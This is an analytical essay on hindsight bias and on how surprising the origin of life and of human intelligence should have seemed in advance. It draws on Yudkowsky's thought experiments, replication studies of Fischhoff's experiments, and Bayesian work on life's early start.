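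Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated two of the classic experiments as closely as they could and found both effects. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment in Brazil. They preregistered the study, committing to a plan beforehand, and found no significant difference between foresight and hindsight estimates. They did find a small effect when they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis.

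| Study | Experiment repeated | Participants | *d* | Chance that a hindsight answer shows more of the bias than a foresight answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Study 1 | Fischhoff's second | 890 | 0.60 | 66% |
| Chen and colleagues, Study 2 | Slovic and Fischhoff's first | 608 | 0.40 | 61% |
| Seda and colleagues | Fischhoff's second | 431 | 0.12 (pooled) | 53% |

The last column is based on picking one person at random from each group, assuming that answers follow a bell curve. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. So even at a *d* of 0.60, many people who know the outcome give lower estimates than people who don't.

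Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the two versions of Fischhoff's experiment. If the 431 Brazilians were divided evenly into one foresight group and four hindsight groups, each group had about 86 people, and a single comparison would have a margin of error of about ±0.3. A study of that size would nearly always detect an effect of 0.60 but would usually miss one of 0.12. So the Brazilian result fits a small bias or none, but not the bias that Chen and colleagues measured. The exact Brazilian figure is doubtful, because a 95% interval for *d* should be nearly symmetric around the estimate, and the printed one, 0.07 to 0.37, is not. At least one of the three numbers may be a misprint.

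The two teams may have had different kinds of participants. Living in Brazil is unlikely to matter much in itself, since Bernstein and colleagues cite evidence of the bias from many cultures, with a few exceptions. Attention may matter more, because participants who skim past the sentence stating the outcome can't be biased by it. The choice of stories could also explain the difference. Fischhoff's own results with the Gurkha war ranged from a strong bias in his first experiment to almost none in his second, and a story that produces a strong bias in one group may produce little in another. These are guesses, and only a study that deliberately varied these factors could decide between them.

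In FORRT's public record of replications, the entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success and two failures for the 1975 paper. The second failure, Pinto (2024), has a key sentence almost identical to one in Seda and colleagues, so the two may come from a single project, and counting them separately would be rash. For Slovic and Fischhoff's paper, FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists only the successful replication by Chen and colleagues.

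Three replications are a small part of the evidence for hindsight bias. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reviewed work that found the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings, and that other researchers have connected with problems in medical diagnosis, patent decisions and the courts. He chose studies that he especially liked, so his review shows how widely the bias occurs but not how often researchers looked for it and failed to find it.

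According to Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Hartmut Blank and colleagues (2026) expected to find hindsight bias among researchers but did not. They asked 351 people presenting research posters at conferences how expected their own results seemed. Many scientists recommend preregistration partly because it should protect researchers from hindsight bias, but those who had preregistered answered much like those who had not (the correlation was −0.01). Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. The survey is only indirect evidence, because they had no record of what each researcher had expected beforehand.

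Fifty years of findings are strong evidence that hindsight bias exists. But its size in one setting is a poor guide to its size in another, and it may be close to zero for a neutral story about strangers.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Part of the variation may arise because people use "hindsight bias" to mean several things. Bernstein and colleagues describe three components. A person may misremember her own forecast ("I said it would happen"), feel that the outcome was inevitable ("it had to happen"), or feel that she foresaw it ("I knew it would happen").

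People can see an outcome as inevitable without thinking they could have foreseen it or misremembering what they expected. For example, a man whose old car breaks down on the motorway may learn from the mechanic that a worn belt was bound to snap that week. He now thinks the breakdown was inevitable, but he doesn't think he could have foreseen it, and he remembers that he expected to get home. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, cite a study of Leipzig's failed bid for the Olympic Games in which people saw the outcome as both inevitable and unforeseeable.

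Hindsight bias about the origin of life can't involve misremembering a forecast, because nobody made one. It can still make the event seem inevitable or foreseeable, and people easily confuse the two. A chemist may come to believe that life was bound to arise on a planet like the early Earth, but an observer who had seen only rocks and gas might still have been unable to predict it.

### When the outcome is too surprising

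Hindsight bias can also reverse, so that people who know an outcome rate it as less foreseeable than people who don't. Chezy Ofir and David Mazursky argued in the 1990s that this happens when an outcome is so surprising that people think they could never have expected it. Mark Pezzo later proposed that surprise makes people look for an explanation. In his account, the outcome comes to seem foreseeable if they find one, but if they don't, they stay surprised and the bias shrinks or reverses. Blank and colleagues call surprise's influence on the bias "quite complex".

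An experiment by Yopchick and Kim (2012), described by Bernstein and colleagues, fits Pezzo's account. People read about an invented battle between two armies, learned who had won, and judged how likely each side's victory would have seemed to someone who did not know the outcome. They showed ordinary hindsight bias if they had read that the winners had better troop discipline, but the bias reversed if they had read that the losers did. An irrelevant detail, such as which army had started by marching west, produced no bias.

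People may have other motives for saying that they didn't foresee an event. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that participants found outcomes less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them than before, and that the drop in foreseeability was larger for bad outcomes than for good ones. People may do this to avoid blame. That motive is unlikely to affect how anyone views the first self-copying molecule, because nobody expects to be blamed for it.

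If Pezzo is right, readers may misjudge the squirrel and the first replicator in opposite directions. Most educated people know how natural selection turns simple organisms into intricate ones, so the squirrel makes sense to them, and they probably underestimate how strange it would have seemed in advance. Nobody has a complete account of how the first replicator arose, so a reader who tries to explain it and gives up may find it more astonishing than an observer who knew chemistry well should have found it.

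### What helps

In his review, Fischhoff wrote that telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it, though helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might. This casts doubt on Yudkowsky's advice to "make a conscious effort to be shocked enough". Someone who tries this cannot tell when they are shocked enough, and could easily overshoot.

Asking people to explain the opposite outcome works better. When Slovic and Fischhoff made people say how a study could have turned out the other way, the bias shrank but did not disappear. The number of reasons matters too. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Lawrence Sanna and others that used the Gurkha war again. People who gave two thoughts about how the war could have ended differently found that ending more likely, while people who had to give ten found it less likely. The first two thoughts come easily,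 but by the seventh or eighth people are struggling, and they seem to take the difficulty as a sign that the other ending couldn't have happened. Similarly, people in earlier experiments thought an illness less likely when its symptoms were hard to picture.

Munnich and colleagues may have accidentally removed hindsight bias from their own experiments. They described four psychological studies to 112 online workers and then to 166 students, and found little sign of the bias in either group. All participants, whether or not they knew the results, had to explain an alternative result before rating their surprise. The researchers suspect that this step removed the bias, but they had no group that skipped it, so there may have been little bias in the first place.

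Some evidence suggests that people can correct themselves when they see clearly what they have to correct. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which participants first judged an outcome in hindsight, giving it an average of 59%. When then asked for a foresight judgment, they lowered it to 49%, a drop about the size of the usual bias. They corrected themselves much better than Fischhoff's students did. Making the two judgments in succession may have shown them that the two were supposed to differ.

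For the origin of life, the opposite outcome is a planet that stays dead. A reader could imagine that no molecule ever forms that can copy itself, or that one does but sunlight breaks it up before it makes a second copy. This exercise will probably make life seem less inevitable, but he can't tell from it whether he has corrected too little or too much. In the laboratory, researchers can check by comparing participants' estimates with those of the foresight group.

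### No foresight group

Fischhoff picked an obscure war so that his students would not know how it had ended. Nobody can do the same with life or human intelligence, because every possible participant already knows that both arose. A psychologist could run a partial version of the experiment. Many adults have never heard that the mitochondria in their cells descend from bacteria that once lived on their own, and they could estimate the chance of such a merger before she told them about it. But they would still know that animals eventually evolved. For inventions, there are written records of what people thought beforehand, and language models trained only on old texts may be able to stand in for participants who don't know the outcome. Neither approach works for life or human intelligence, because no text predates them.

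Learning related facts can also distort people's memory of what they once expected. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a finding by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) that people's memories of their estimates shifted even when the true values they learned were for other objects of the same kind. Someone imagining the lifeless universe would therefore have to set aside what they know about DNA, fossils and how yeast grows, as well as the fact that life began.

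The size of the bias therefore has to be inferred, and the experiments suggest very different answers. Suppose a well-informed observer of lifeless matter should have given self-copying molecules a credence of one in a million, or 19.9 bits of surprisal. If hindsight doubles the odds, as it did on average in Fischhoff's first experiment, a modern reader would say about two in a million and lose only one bit, which would hardly matter. But Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line to their students' recollections. According to that line, when students had put an event near 0% and later believed it had happened, they remembered having given it about 54%. A shift that large would remove nearly all of the surprise.

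Neither figure can be safely applied to the origin of life. Fischhoff's outcomes had all started between 6% and 44%, and he found that the multiplying effect was larger for the less likely ones, so a doubling may be too low for something very improbable. The Nixon line rests on few judgments at the bottom of the scale, from students trying to remember numbers they had once written down. The bias may even reverse if readers can't make sense of how the first replicator arose. How surprising life seems to a reader is therefore weak evidence of what an observer should have expected. A better estimate would have to start from what that observer could have known about matter and how it behaves.

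## The first replicator as seen before there was life

The spirit in Yudkowsky's November 2008 story had been watching matter for about nine billion years when life began. It knew that gas collects into stars, that planets form around stars, and that stars burn out. Yudkowsky gave the spirit no concept of life or intelligence, and it couldn't get one by examining itself, so it based all its expectations on lifeless things.

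### Before copying

In Yudkowsky's description of the lifeless universe, how often the spirit came across something depended on how likely it was to form and how long it then lasted. For example, lightning in a desert might fuse sand into a glass tube once a year, and each tube might last a thousand years. Dust devils might form there ten times a day and last five minutes. The spirit would usually find about a thousand tubes and no dust devil, although dust devils form 3,650 times as often.

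None of these things passed on the properties that made it last. If one star burned longer than its neighbours, the next star was no more likely to do the same. Yudkowsky called this blind search because each new object is a random draw, independent of earlier ones. Blind search rarely produces anything intricate. He measured intricacy in bits, on the same scale as surprisal, so a 40-bit pattern should turn up about once in a trillion draws. A 1,000-bit pattern would take about 10³⁰¹ draws, so he would not expect to find one anywhere in the universe.

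He acknowledged that the draws were not fully independent. A long-lived star makes planets more likely, and a planet with pools of water makes the building blocks of RNA, a chain molecule closely related to DNA, more likely. The first replicator may have been a ring of chemicals in which each helped the next to form, and the last helped the first. The ring would then copy itself, even if no single molecule in it could.

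Yudkowsky also wrote in the story, *The First World Takeover*, that nothing much happened in those nine billion years. A commenter on a rerun of it disagreed. The spirit would have seen the first atomic nuclei, then chemistry, stars, galaxies and black holes, and probably could not have predicted any of them. A spirit that remembered all these surprises should have been slower to call anything absurd. But most of them came within the first billion years or so, and the spirit could have forgotten them during the long quiet period that followed.

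### Copies and errors

A replicator adds a third reason for seeing a lot of something, which is that it makes more of itself. Yudkowsky illustrated this with invented numbers. Say that someone who examines things at random, on every planet with tidal pools, has a chance of 10⁻³⁰ of coming across a particular molecule that formed by accident. If that molecule makes 10¹⁰ copies of itself, the chance becomes

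10⁻³⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

and the surprisal of finding one drops from about 100 bits to 66. He did not know whether ten billion copies was too many or too few for one pool, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

Even then, the first replicator is extremely rare. If every copy were perfect, the same molecule would multiply in the pool until the material ran out, and nothing else would follow. Yudkowsky thought the errors in copying mattered far more than the number of copies. Most errors produce a molecule that copies itself badly or not at all. Occasionally, one produces a better copier, which leaves more copies than its rivals, and errors in those copies produce variations on the improved version. This is cumulative search, in which each step starts from earlier successes.

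By his numbers, searching near something that already works is much easier than searching blindly. Suppose the molecule is a strand of RNA 45 letters long. RNA has four letters, so there are 135 ways to change a single letter in the strand. If one in a hundred of the ten billion copies has a single error, each of those 135 variants will appear about 740,000 times. Finding a particular one by blind search might take 10³⁰ draws.

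Yudkowsky regarded the quantity of living material as only a measure of progress. He wrote that replacing several tons of early replicators with a few dozen modern cells would have moved life ahead by billions of years, and that its total mass would have recovered after a few doublings. He also suggested a small worm as a replacement, but a commenter pointed out that the worm eats rotting plants and would soon starve. The algae would do better, but how well an organism copies itself depends on what else is alive.

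He may also have understated how much copying accuracy matters. If each letter has a 1% chance of being miscopied, 64% of the copies of a 45-letter strand will be perfect. For a strand ten times as long, only about 1% will be perfect, so errors may spoil an improvement before it can spread. A longer replicator therefore needs more accurate copying, but a molecule that copies more accurately may itself have to be longer. This gives the spirit a reasonable basis for thinking that replicators would stay small.

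### The replicator and the squirrel

The spirit could be surprised that a replicator forms at all, and then that replicators lead to squirrels. Yudkowsky imagined that he would have taken the first surprise quite well, and might have been delighted to learn that things could be common because they were good at copying themselves. But he doubted that he would have foreseen how a replicator could lead to amoebas, birds and people, and thought he might have expected it to spread to the walls of its tidal pool and stop.

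Someone who then described a squirrel would have sounded mad to the spirit, which had seen nothing like one. The spirit would have thought that even if a squirrel could copy itself well once it existed, forming one by accident would take absurdly long. A whole forest of different creatures would have seemed even less plausible, since a single small molecule had taken nine billion years to form.

These are good arguments about blind search, but the spirit wrongly applies them after copying has begun. It can accept the replicator because it is one small molecule of ordinary atoms, formed by one very lucky accident. But it thinks a squirrel needs a separate accident for the eyes, the heart, the tail and everything else, all at once.

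To correct this mistake, the spirit needed a causal model. It could have noticed that copies inherit errors, that some errors improve copying, and that the process repeats, and concluded that better copiers would take over the pool. But it couldn't have predicted squirrels, because it had no way of knowing how far the improvements would go. If it had predicted that life would stay mostly microscopic, it would have been right for about three billion years.

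Yudkowsky admits that he probably would not have guessed any of this himself. If hardly anyone could have predicted squirrels, the spirit can't be blamed for failing to do so. It erred in being nearly certain that nothing like them would ever exist, when it had just seen a new process begin and didn't know where it led.

### Blind and cumulative search

The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated the difference in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. He took a line of 28 characters from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", and imagined a monkey trying to type it on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar. There are 27²⁸ possible lines of that length, or about 10⁴⁰. A monkey that typed a billion random lines a second would need, on average, about 27 trillion times the age of the universe to produce the line.

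Dawkins then wrote a program that started with a random line and made many copies of it with occasional errors. In each generation, it kept the copy that most resembled the target and copied that one next. It reached the target within dozens of generations, 43 in his first run.

A combination lock works in a similar way. If a lock has 28 dials with 27 positions each, and opens only when every dial is right, a thief may have to try all 10⁴⁰ settings. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, he needs at most 27 tries per dial, or 756 altogether. The spirit's estimate for the squirrel assumes a lock that doesn't click.

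But Dawkins's program makes cumulative search easier than it is in nature, because it has a fixed target and rewards every correct letter even while the line is still gibberish. Natural selection has no target, as Dawkins himself stressed, and an intermediate stage such as half an eye has to be useful at the time to survive. The program therefore shows how fast cumulative search can be when a path of small improvements leads to the result. People know from fossils and from comparing living species that such paths led from simple organisms to squirrels, but the spirit had no such evidence.

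A commenter under Yudkowsky's story objected that lifeless processes optimise too. Lightning takes a short path to the ground, cracks follow the weakest line through a rock, and rainwater takes short routes to the sea. The objection is right, and Yudkowsky was wrong to say that nothing else in the universe was even trying. A river's improvements can even accumulate, since water deepens a channel and a deeper channel carries more water. But one river's route doesn't help a river on another mountain, whereas a replicator's descendants inherit its improvements and can add more. Another commenter noted that the goal of a search matters too. A brain that formed by chance and could only search for good chess strategies would have had very little effect on the world.

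### Why "it happened" doesn't reveal the chance

Dawkins's program begins with copying already in place, so it can't be used to estimate how likely the first replicator was. Yudkowsky suspected that the chance was very low, because otherwise life would be common around other stars. Commenters replied that life might be common but hard to detect from Earth, or that the rare step might be a later one, such as the evolution of intelligence. Hanson thought it more likely than not that life had started somewhere before the Earth existed.

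The origin of life could have been very unlikely even though it happened. An observation selection effect distorts our evidence about how likely it was, because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. A pollster who phones people to ask whether their telephone works will get a yes from everyone who answers, whether 99% of the town's telephones work or 1%. Similarly, everyone who asks whether life began on their planet will find that it did.

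Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, describes a version of this argument that the physicist Brandon Carter made in 1983. Carter compared the hypothesis that abiogenesis (the origin of life from lifeless matter) is easy on planets like Earth with the hypothesis that it is hard. Anyone making the comparison lives on a planet with life, so observing life on their own planet has a probability of 1 under either hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, this observation doesn't change the odds between them.

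Whitmire rejects this. He argues that when a coin has come up heads three times, people still ask how likely that was before the tosses, and don't assign it a probability of 1 because it has already happened. He also points out that your existence is evidence about whether your parents were using contraception. He takes the yearly chance of conception to be 85% without it and 1% with it, so starting from even odds, you should be about 99% sure that they weren't. He treats the origin of life the same way. Starting from even odds, and assuming that life had less than a one in ten chance of arising on Earth if abiogenesis is hard, he puts the probability that abiogenesis is easy above 91%.

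The contraception example is persuasive, but it differs from the origin of life because the world contains both couples who use contraception and couples who don't. Most people were born to couples who weren't using it, so most people who reason this way will be right. Whitmire assumes that abiogenesis is either easy on all Earth-like planets or hard on all of them. If it is hard, a big enough universe will still have a few planets with observers, and every observer who follows his argument will be wrong.

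So the number of planets matters. In Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, the probability that observers arise on at least one of *N* suitable planets, when each has a chance *q*, is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

With a million planets and a one in 100 chance of observers arising on each, observers almost certainly exist somewhere. If the chance is one in 100,000, the probability that they exist somewhere is still 99.995%, so their existence gives almost no reason to prefer the first figure to the second. But if the chance is one in a billion, that probability is only 0.1%, so their existence counts heavily against that figure. With *N* planets, it rules out only chances well below one in *N*. There may be far more than a million planets, which would allow far smaller chances.

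Some people reason differently about their own existence. The statistician Radford Neal proposed in 2006 that you should ask how likely it was that someone with exactly your memories would exist. More life means more chances for such a person, so your existence favours theories with a lot of life. Brewer and colleagues apply this rule to a woman who has spent her whole life in a cell and has never seen the sky. If she starts with no idea how common life is, even to an order of magnitude, she should become 99.9% sure that it arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. They take this as a reason to reject the rule, but philosophers have not settled the question, and anyone who accepts Neal's rule should think life much more common.

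### What the early start adds

Life also seems to have begun soon after the Earth became habitable, but this may not mean that it starts easily. Intelligent beings took about four billion years to evolve here. If they always take a long time, then life must have started early on any planet where someone is wondering about this. The timing would then be, in the words of *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), "a selection effect, not a rate measurement".

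Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, worked out how much evidence is left after allowing for this. They assumed that life has the same chance of starting in every year that conditions are right. If life starts readily, an early start is almost certain. If it is very rare, on the few planets where it starts in time to produce observers, it is equally likely to start at any point in the available period. Suppose life could have started at any time in a period of three billion years and still led to people by now, and that it started within the first 0.2 billion years. A start that early has a one in 15 chance if life is rare, so the evidence favours common life by a factor of 15.

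| Spiegel and Turner's case | Longest that life may have taken to start (billion years) | Longest it could have taken and still led to people by now | Factor in favour of common life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Optimistic | 0.2 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Hypothetical | 0.01 | 3.0 | 300 |

They had no direct evidence for the last case and included it only to see what it would take to be decisive.

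The answer also depends heavily on the range of rates assumed at the start. In the optimistic case, Spiegel and Turner first considered rates from one origin in a trillion years to a thousand in a billion years, and gave each power of ten the same weight. The evidence then lowered the chance that life starts less than once in a billion years from 50% to about 12%. If the range extends down to roughly one origin in the observable universe, the same formula lowers that chance from 88% to nearly 40%.

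Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long intelligence takes to evolve. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated this as unknown and calculated the smallest factor by which the evidence could favour a fast start to life over a slow one. The factor was 2.8 when he dated early life by undisputed microfossils from 3.465 billion years ago, and 8.7 when he used carbon from 4.1 billion years ago that may have come from living things.

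Other researchers have since dated the last universal common ancestor, from which all known life descends, to 4.2 billion years ago. Kipping (2025) found in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* that this date raises the factor to about 13. The factor stayed at 10 or more when he varied how long the Earth will remain habitable, and even when he assumed that an earlier civilisation had arisen 535 million years ago. He warned that the new date may be wrong, and that planets like the early Earth may be rare.

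A factor of 13 raises a 50% estimate of a fast start to 93%, but it raises a 1% estimate to only about 12%, and a one-in-a-million estimate to 13 in a million. It also doesn't show how rare life is if it is rare. Once the chance of life starting is low enough, an early start is equally likely on the planets where life does start, whether those are one planet in a thousand or one in 10²⁰. Brewer and colleagues showed that Kipping's formula and an earlier one of Brewer's, which had seemed to conflict, are compatible and differ in which facts they treat as already known. They too concluded that the early start does not rule out very rare life.

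We would learn much more from a second origin of life. As Spiegel and Turner note, people had to find themselves on a planet with life, but nothing guaranteed that they would also find it on Mars. If they found life there that had begun independently, very low rates of life's origin would become much harder to believe. Likewise, the pollster would learn more by picking a house from a map and trying the telephone herself.

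### Starting from chemistry

The spirit couldn't use any of this, because it had to judge before life began. It would have had to work from chemistry, as biochemists do when they try to build a replicator from RNA. Until recently, the RNA molecules they had found that could copy other RNA were more than 150 letters long, according to *The Non-Coding RNA Journal Club*. There are about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 150 letters, and one molecule of each would weigh far more than the observable universe. We shouldn't expect a molecule that can copy RNA to form by chance unless a great many of those sequences can do it.

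In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) describe a much smaller ribozyme. They started with random RNA, selected the strands that best joined pieces of RNA together, and trimmed the winner to 45 letters. It works in partly frozen water and builds from ready-made blocks of three letters. RNA copies itself by making a matching strand and then using that strand as a mould to make the original again. The new molecule can do both steps, but ScienceAlert notes that it did them in separate reactions, so it is not yet a full replicator. *Brave new RNA world(s)*, a review of the field, calls such systems "far from open-ended evolution", which would also be needed to produce squirrels.

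One copy each of every possible 45-letter strand would together weigh about 30 tonnes, which a planet could easily hold. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Bridging the gap from chemistry to life* says that RNA molecules with this ability are probably much more common than scientists had thought. That seems likely, since the team would have been very lucky to find the only one. But nobody knows how common they are. If exactly one 45-letter sequence works, a random strand has about a 10⁻²⁷ chance of matching it, which is close to the figure Yudkowsky made up. If one in a trillion works, a gram of random strands would contain about 40 million that do. Chemists would also have to explain how strands of that length formed on a lifeless planet. The spirit could have watched all these reactions and still been unsure, by many powers of ten, how long it would have to wait.

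## Human intelligence as seen before it had done anything

Yudkowsky's second thought experiment is set about four billion years after the first. Animals have brains, and a few apes, the hominids, have begun to talk and to chip stones into handaxes. The Believer and the Skeptic have never encountered an intelligence and are unaware of their own.

Evolution takes hundreds of thousands of years to produce a new complex adaptation. The Believer thinks that hominid brains, helped by language, will build on one another's work and produce whole machines about a thousand times faster, within millennia or even centuries. The Skeptic had thought she meant about 50% faster. Evolution has a head start of four billion years, so at that speed brains would need another eight billion to catch up, and the Sun would swell up before then.

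### Where the Skeptic went wrong

The Skeptic knows a lot about evolution, and most of his facts are right. His trouble comes from what he assumes along with them.

| Argument | What the Skeptic knew | What he also assumed |
|---|---|---|
| No precedent | Brains had existed for hundreds of millions of years and had designed no complex machines | Hominid brains would do no better |
| Diminishing returns | Improvements usually help less and less | Progress would depend on better brains |
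| No ribosomes | Brains can't make proteins, which cells make with ribosomes | Complex machines have to come from something like a ribosome |
| Chimpanzees | They share 95% of the hominids' genome | They would therefore be 95% as good with ideas |

The argument from precedent was reasonable. Even the handaxe was poor evidence for the Believer, because hominids made it in much the same way for more than a million years. But language let people keep improvements that were not in their genes. If a woman found a better way to fix a stone point to a stick, her neighbours could copy it, and their children could improve it further. The closest precedent for this cumulative search was the first replicator, which the Believer mentions. The Skeptic answers that replicators support his side, since evolution has needed millions of years to make much progress.

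The Skeptic also thinks that brains can't be much faster than evolution, because it takes millions of real-world tests to tell whether a mutation helps. The Believer answers that brains can use "abstraction", but she explains it so badly that he mocks it as magic. She means that testing one design tells a brain something about other designs. Someone who has seen three logs float can build a raft from a fourth without testing it first, and knows not to try a boulder. The Skeptic could have worked this out from a frog, which catches a fly it has never seen before by predicting where the fly will be.

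On diminishing returns, the Believer points out that hominid brains have kept growing, which suggests that a bigger brain is still worth having. The Skeptic puts the growth down to sexual selection, meaning that big brains attracted mates. Both explanations fit the growth, so it couldn't settle the argument. The growth later stopped. People 300,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, and so did Neanderthals. The Skeptic may therefore have been right about brains, but nearly all later progress came from accumulating knowledge, as the Believer had predicted. Researchers still disagree about what this history shows. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) lists hominid evolution among the disputed evidence on how quickly an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down a formal curve of the returns it expects from investment in intelligence,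 and say which curves it thinks history rules out.

The Skeptic's worst argument is about ribosomes. Without them, he says, the hominids will run around the plains "in really optimized patterns until they get tired and fall over". If brains need ribosomes, he is happy to wait a hundred million years for those to evolve. The Believer says that the hominids will think of a way. The Skeptic is right that this explains nothing, since she could say the same about anything. But he has already seen hominids making handaxes, which contain no protein. He only has to imagine them using one tool to make a better one. People eventually made steam engines this way, and in 1978 they put a human gene into bacteria and had the bacteria's ribosomes make insulin.

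### Why not chimpanzees?

The Skeptic's best question is why only the hominids should take off. Chimpanzees split from them only a few million years ago, and most close relatives he had seen had similar abilities. If hominids can trade ideas, he says, chimpanzees should do it 95% as well. Even if chimpanzees were worse at everything, hominids would gain by trading with them. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him and using the time to operate. The Believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything the chimpanzee can offer in return is worth, just as the surgeon would do her own typing if every letter took an hour to explain.

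This reply is correct, but it doesn't explain why chimpanzees should be so hard to teach. When the Skeptic presses her, the Believer admits that this is a good question and offers several guesses. Early learning may make later learning faster, so that a small advantage grows throughout childhood. A brain may need to reach some threshold before it can control itself. The whole thing may fail if one part is missing. She adds that all of these may be true at once and that they are hard to separate.

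The Skeptic mistakenly treated ability as proportional to shared DNA. A telephone number with nine of its ten digits correct will not reach the right person. He had already seen a counterexample, because a caterpillar has the same genome as the butterfly it becomes, but only the butterfly can fly. The percentage of shared DNA also depends on what one counts. *intelligence explosion*, a website that retells the thought experiment, gives the figure as 99% of coding DNA and suggests that an observer might have expected the human brain to speed things up by perhaps 50%.

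The Skeptic was wrong about the outcome, since there are now more than eight billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Hanson, commenting under the dialogue, attributed the gap to the species barrier, which kept useful human genes from reaching chimpanzees. But the Skeptic also asked what made the human brain different, and had good reason to be unhappy with the explanation, because nobody has fully answered that question. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) write in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that anthropologists struggle to find any single trait that explains human technology and is missing in other animals.

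### The Believer's timid predictions

After a speech about having the courage to sound ridiculous, the Believer predicts that in a billion years, more highly evolved brains will design a complete machine with a thousand parts in as little as one decade. The Boeing 747 had about six million parts and first flew less than three years after Pan Am ordered it in 1966. Nobody knows when hominids began to talk, but if it was 200,000 years before the 747, the Believer's estimate of a billion years was about 5,000 times too long.

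Her other predictions are harder to judge. She expects it could take as little as a million years to get from a way of storing information accurately to machines as complicated as cells. Writing is about 5,000 years old and nobody has yet built such a machine from scratch, so it is too early to tell whether she is right. She also gives a 10% chance that a brain the size of a planet could produce a complex new design in a day. The Skeptic chokes at this, but the prediction can't be tested because no such brain exists.

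Yudkowsky's joke is that even someone trying not to mind sounding silly stays too close to what she has seen. But the Believer was too cautious about the one lineage that went on to build aeroplanes, and she had the advantage of seeing it already at work, so her error doesn't mean forecasters should multiply their boldest guesses by 5,000. One commenter noted that an observer at a random time before human brains appeared would have found it much harder to say when anything would happen.

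### A Believer in ants

An obvious weakness of the dialogue as evidence is that Yudkowsky knew the outcome and wrote both parts. He could let the Believer guess that ideas would matter more than genes, and have the Skeptic object that a search space, unlike a bug, can't be eaten. One way to test the dialogue's fairness is to have the Believer argue for a different animal.

Some ants began farming fungus more than 50 million years ago. They grow it in underground gardens, weed it, and divide the work among themselves. Suppose the Believer, watching the first of them, predicts that in another twenty million years ants will be draining swamps and controlling the forest. She reasons that no animal has ever farmed before, and that a colony that controls its own food can grow, divide its work more finely, farm better, and so grow again. The Skeptic objects that ants have tiny brains, that nothing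 like this has ever happened, and that they have no means of draining a swamp. The Believer replies that nothing like the first replicator had ever happened either, and that the ants will find a way. Some of their descendants now live in colonies of several million, but they still farm fungus and do not drain swamps or control the forest.

Most of the Believer's arguments for hominids work just as well for ants, so they can't explain why she was right about hominids. The best evidence would have been tools that kept improving while the hominids' bodies stayed the same, but an observer would have seen little of this for most of the time that hominids made handaxes.

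Surprisal gives a rough measure of how badly the Believer and the Skeptic would have done by arguing this way every time. Suppose that 100 lineages did something as new as farming, and only one went on to build machines. A Believer who gave each lineage a 50% chance would incur one bit of surprisal per lineage, or 100 bits in total. A Skeptic who gave each a one-in-a-million chance would incur almost none on the 99 failures and about 20 bits on the success. Someone who gave each a 1% chance would do best, with about eight bits in total. The numbers are invented, but they show how the Skeptic could be far too confident and still be a better forecaster than the Believer, which is hidden in a dialogue about only the one success.

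### The later versions

In 2025 Yudkowsky wrote a much longer version, a story in which two intelligent machines, Klurl and Trapaucius, argue about humans. Trapaucius had started life on Earth as an experiment, and when he last visited, 20,000 years ago, people were using bows and arrows. Klurl worries that they may have nuclear weapons by now. Trapaucius considers this impossible. He argues that human hands could never spin a centrifuge fast enough to separate uranium, that nobody lives long enough to learn all the necessary skills, and that human brain cells are ten million times slower than the parts of a machine's mind.

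Klurl answers that people might find other sources of energy and divide the work so that nobody has to understand all of it. He argues that their slow brains support his side, because people who think that slowly needed very little thought to get from fire to the bow, and could do a great deal more in 20,000 years. The machines arrive to find thousands of nuclear warheads mounted on missiles. Trapaucius still decides that his reasoning had been sound by a wide margin, because the missiles couldn't take their ship by surprise.

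Trapaucius is a clearer case of absurdity bias than the Skeptic of 2008 because he has less excuse. The Skeptic had never seen a mind do anything. Trapaucius builds space stations for a living and knows that an engineer who lacks a strong enough tool will make one, but he refuses to apply this to creatures made of meat.

The longest part of the story is about what humans will want. Trapaucius expects them to obey him as their creator and hand over their precious metals. Klurl thinks obedience is only one of a great many possibilities, and suggests they might instead feel some mixture of "love", "imitation" and "respect" toward other humans. This guess is suspiciously accurate, since Klurl is a machine that has never met a human.

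Some readers thought this was cheating. One wrote a parody in which a character worries that a random number generator will produce 8,888,888,888, refutes several silly arguments that it won't, and watches the number come up. Another reader defended the story, saying that Klurl never claims to know what people will be like, only that Trapaucius can't rule these things out. That defence is right about what Klurl says, but a reader who sees his examples come true one after another may well think he predicted them.

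Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used the idea again that year in the first chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine gods competing for control of the Earth, each with its own kind of creature. The hominid-god announces that he has nearly won. The other gods are puzzled, since his animals have no armour, claws or poison, and he explains that their advantage is the brain. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*, lists among the chapter's topics whether intelligence has a practical ceiling, which is the Skeptic's point about diminishing returns. The parable is easier to follow than the dialogue but has the same weakness, because an ant-god could have made the same announcement.

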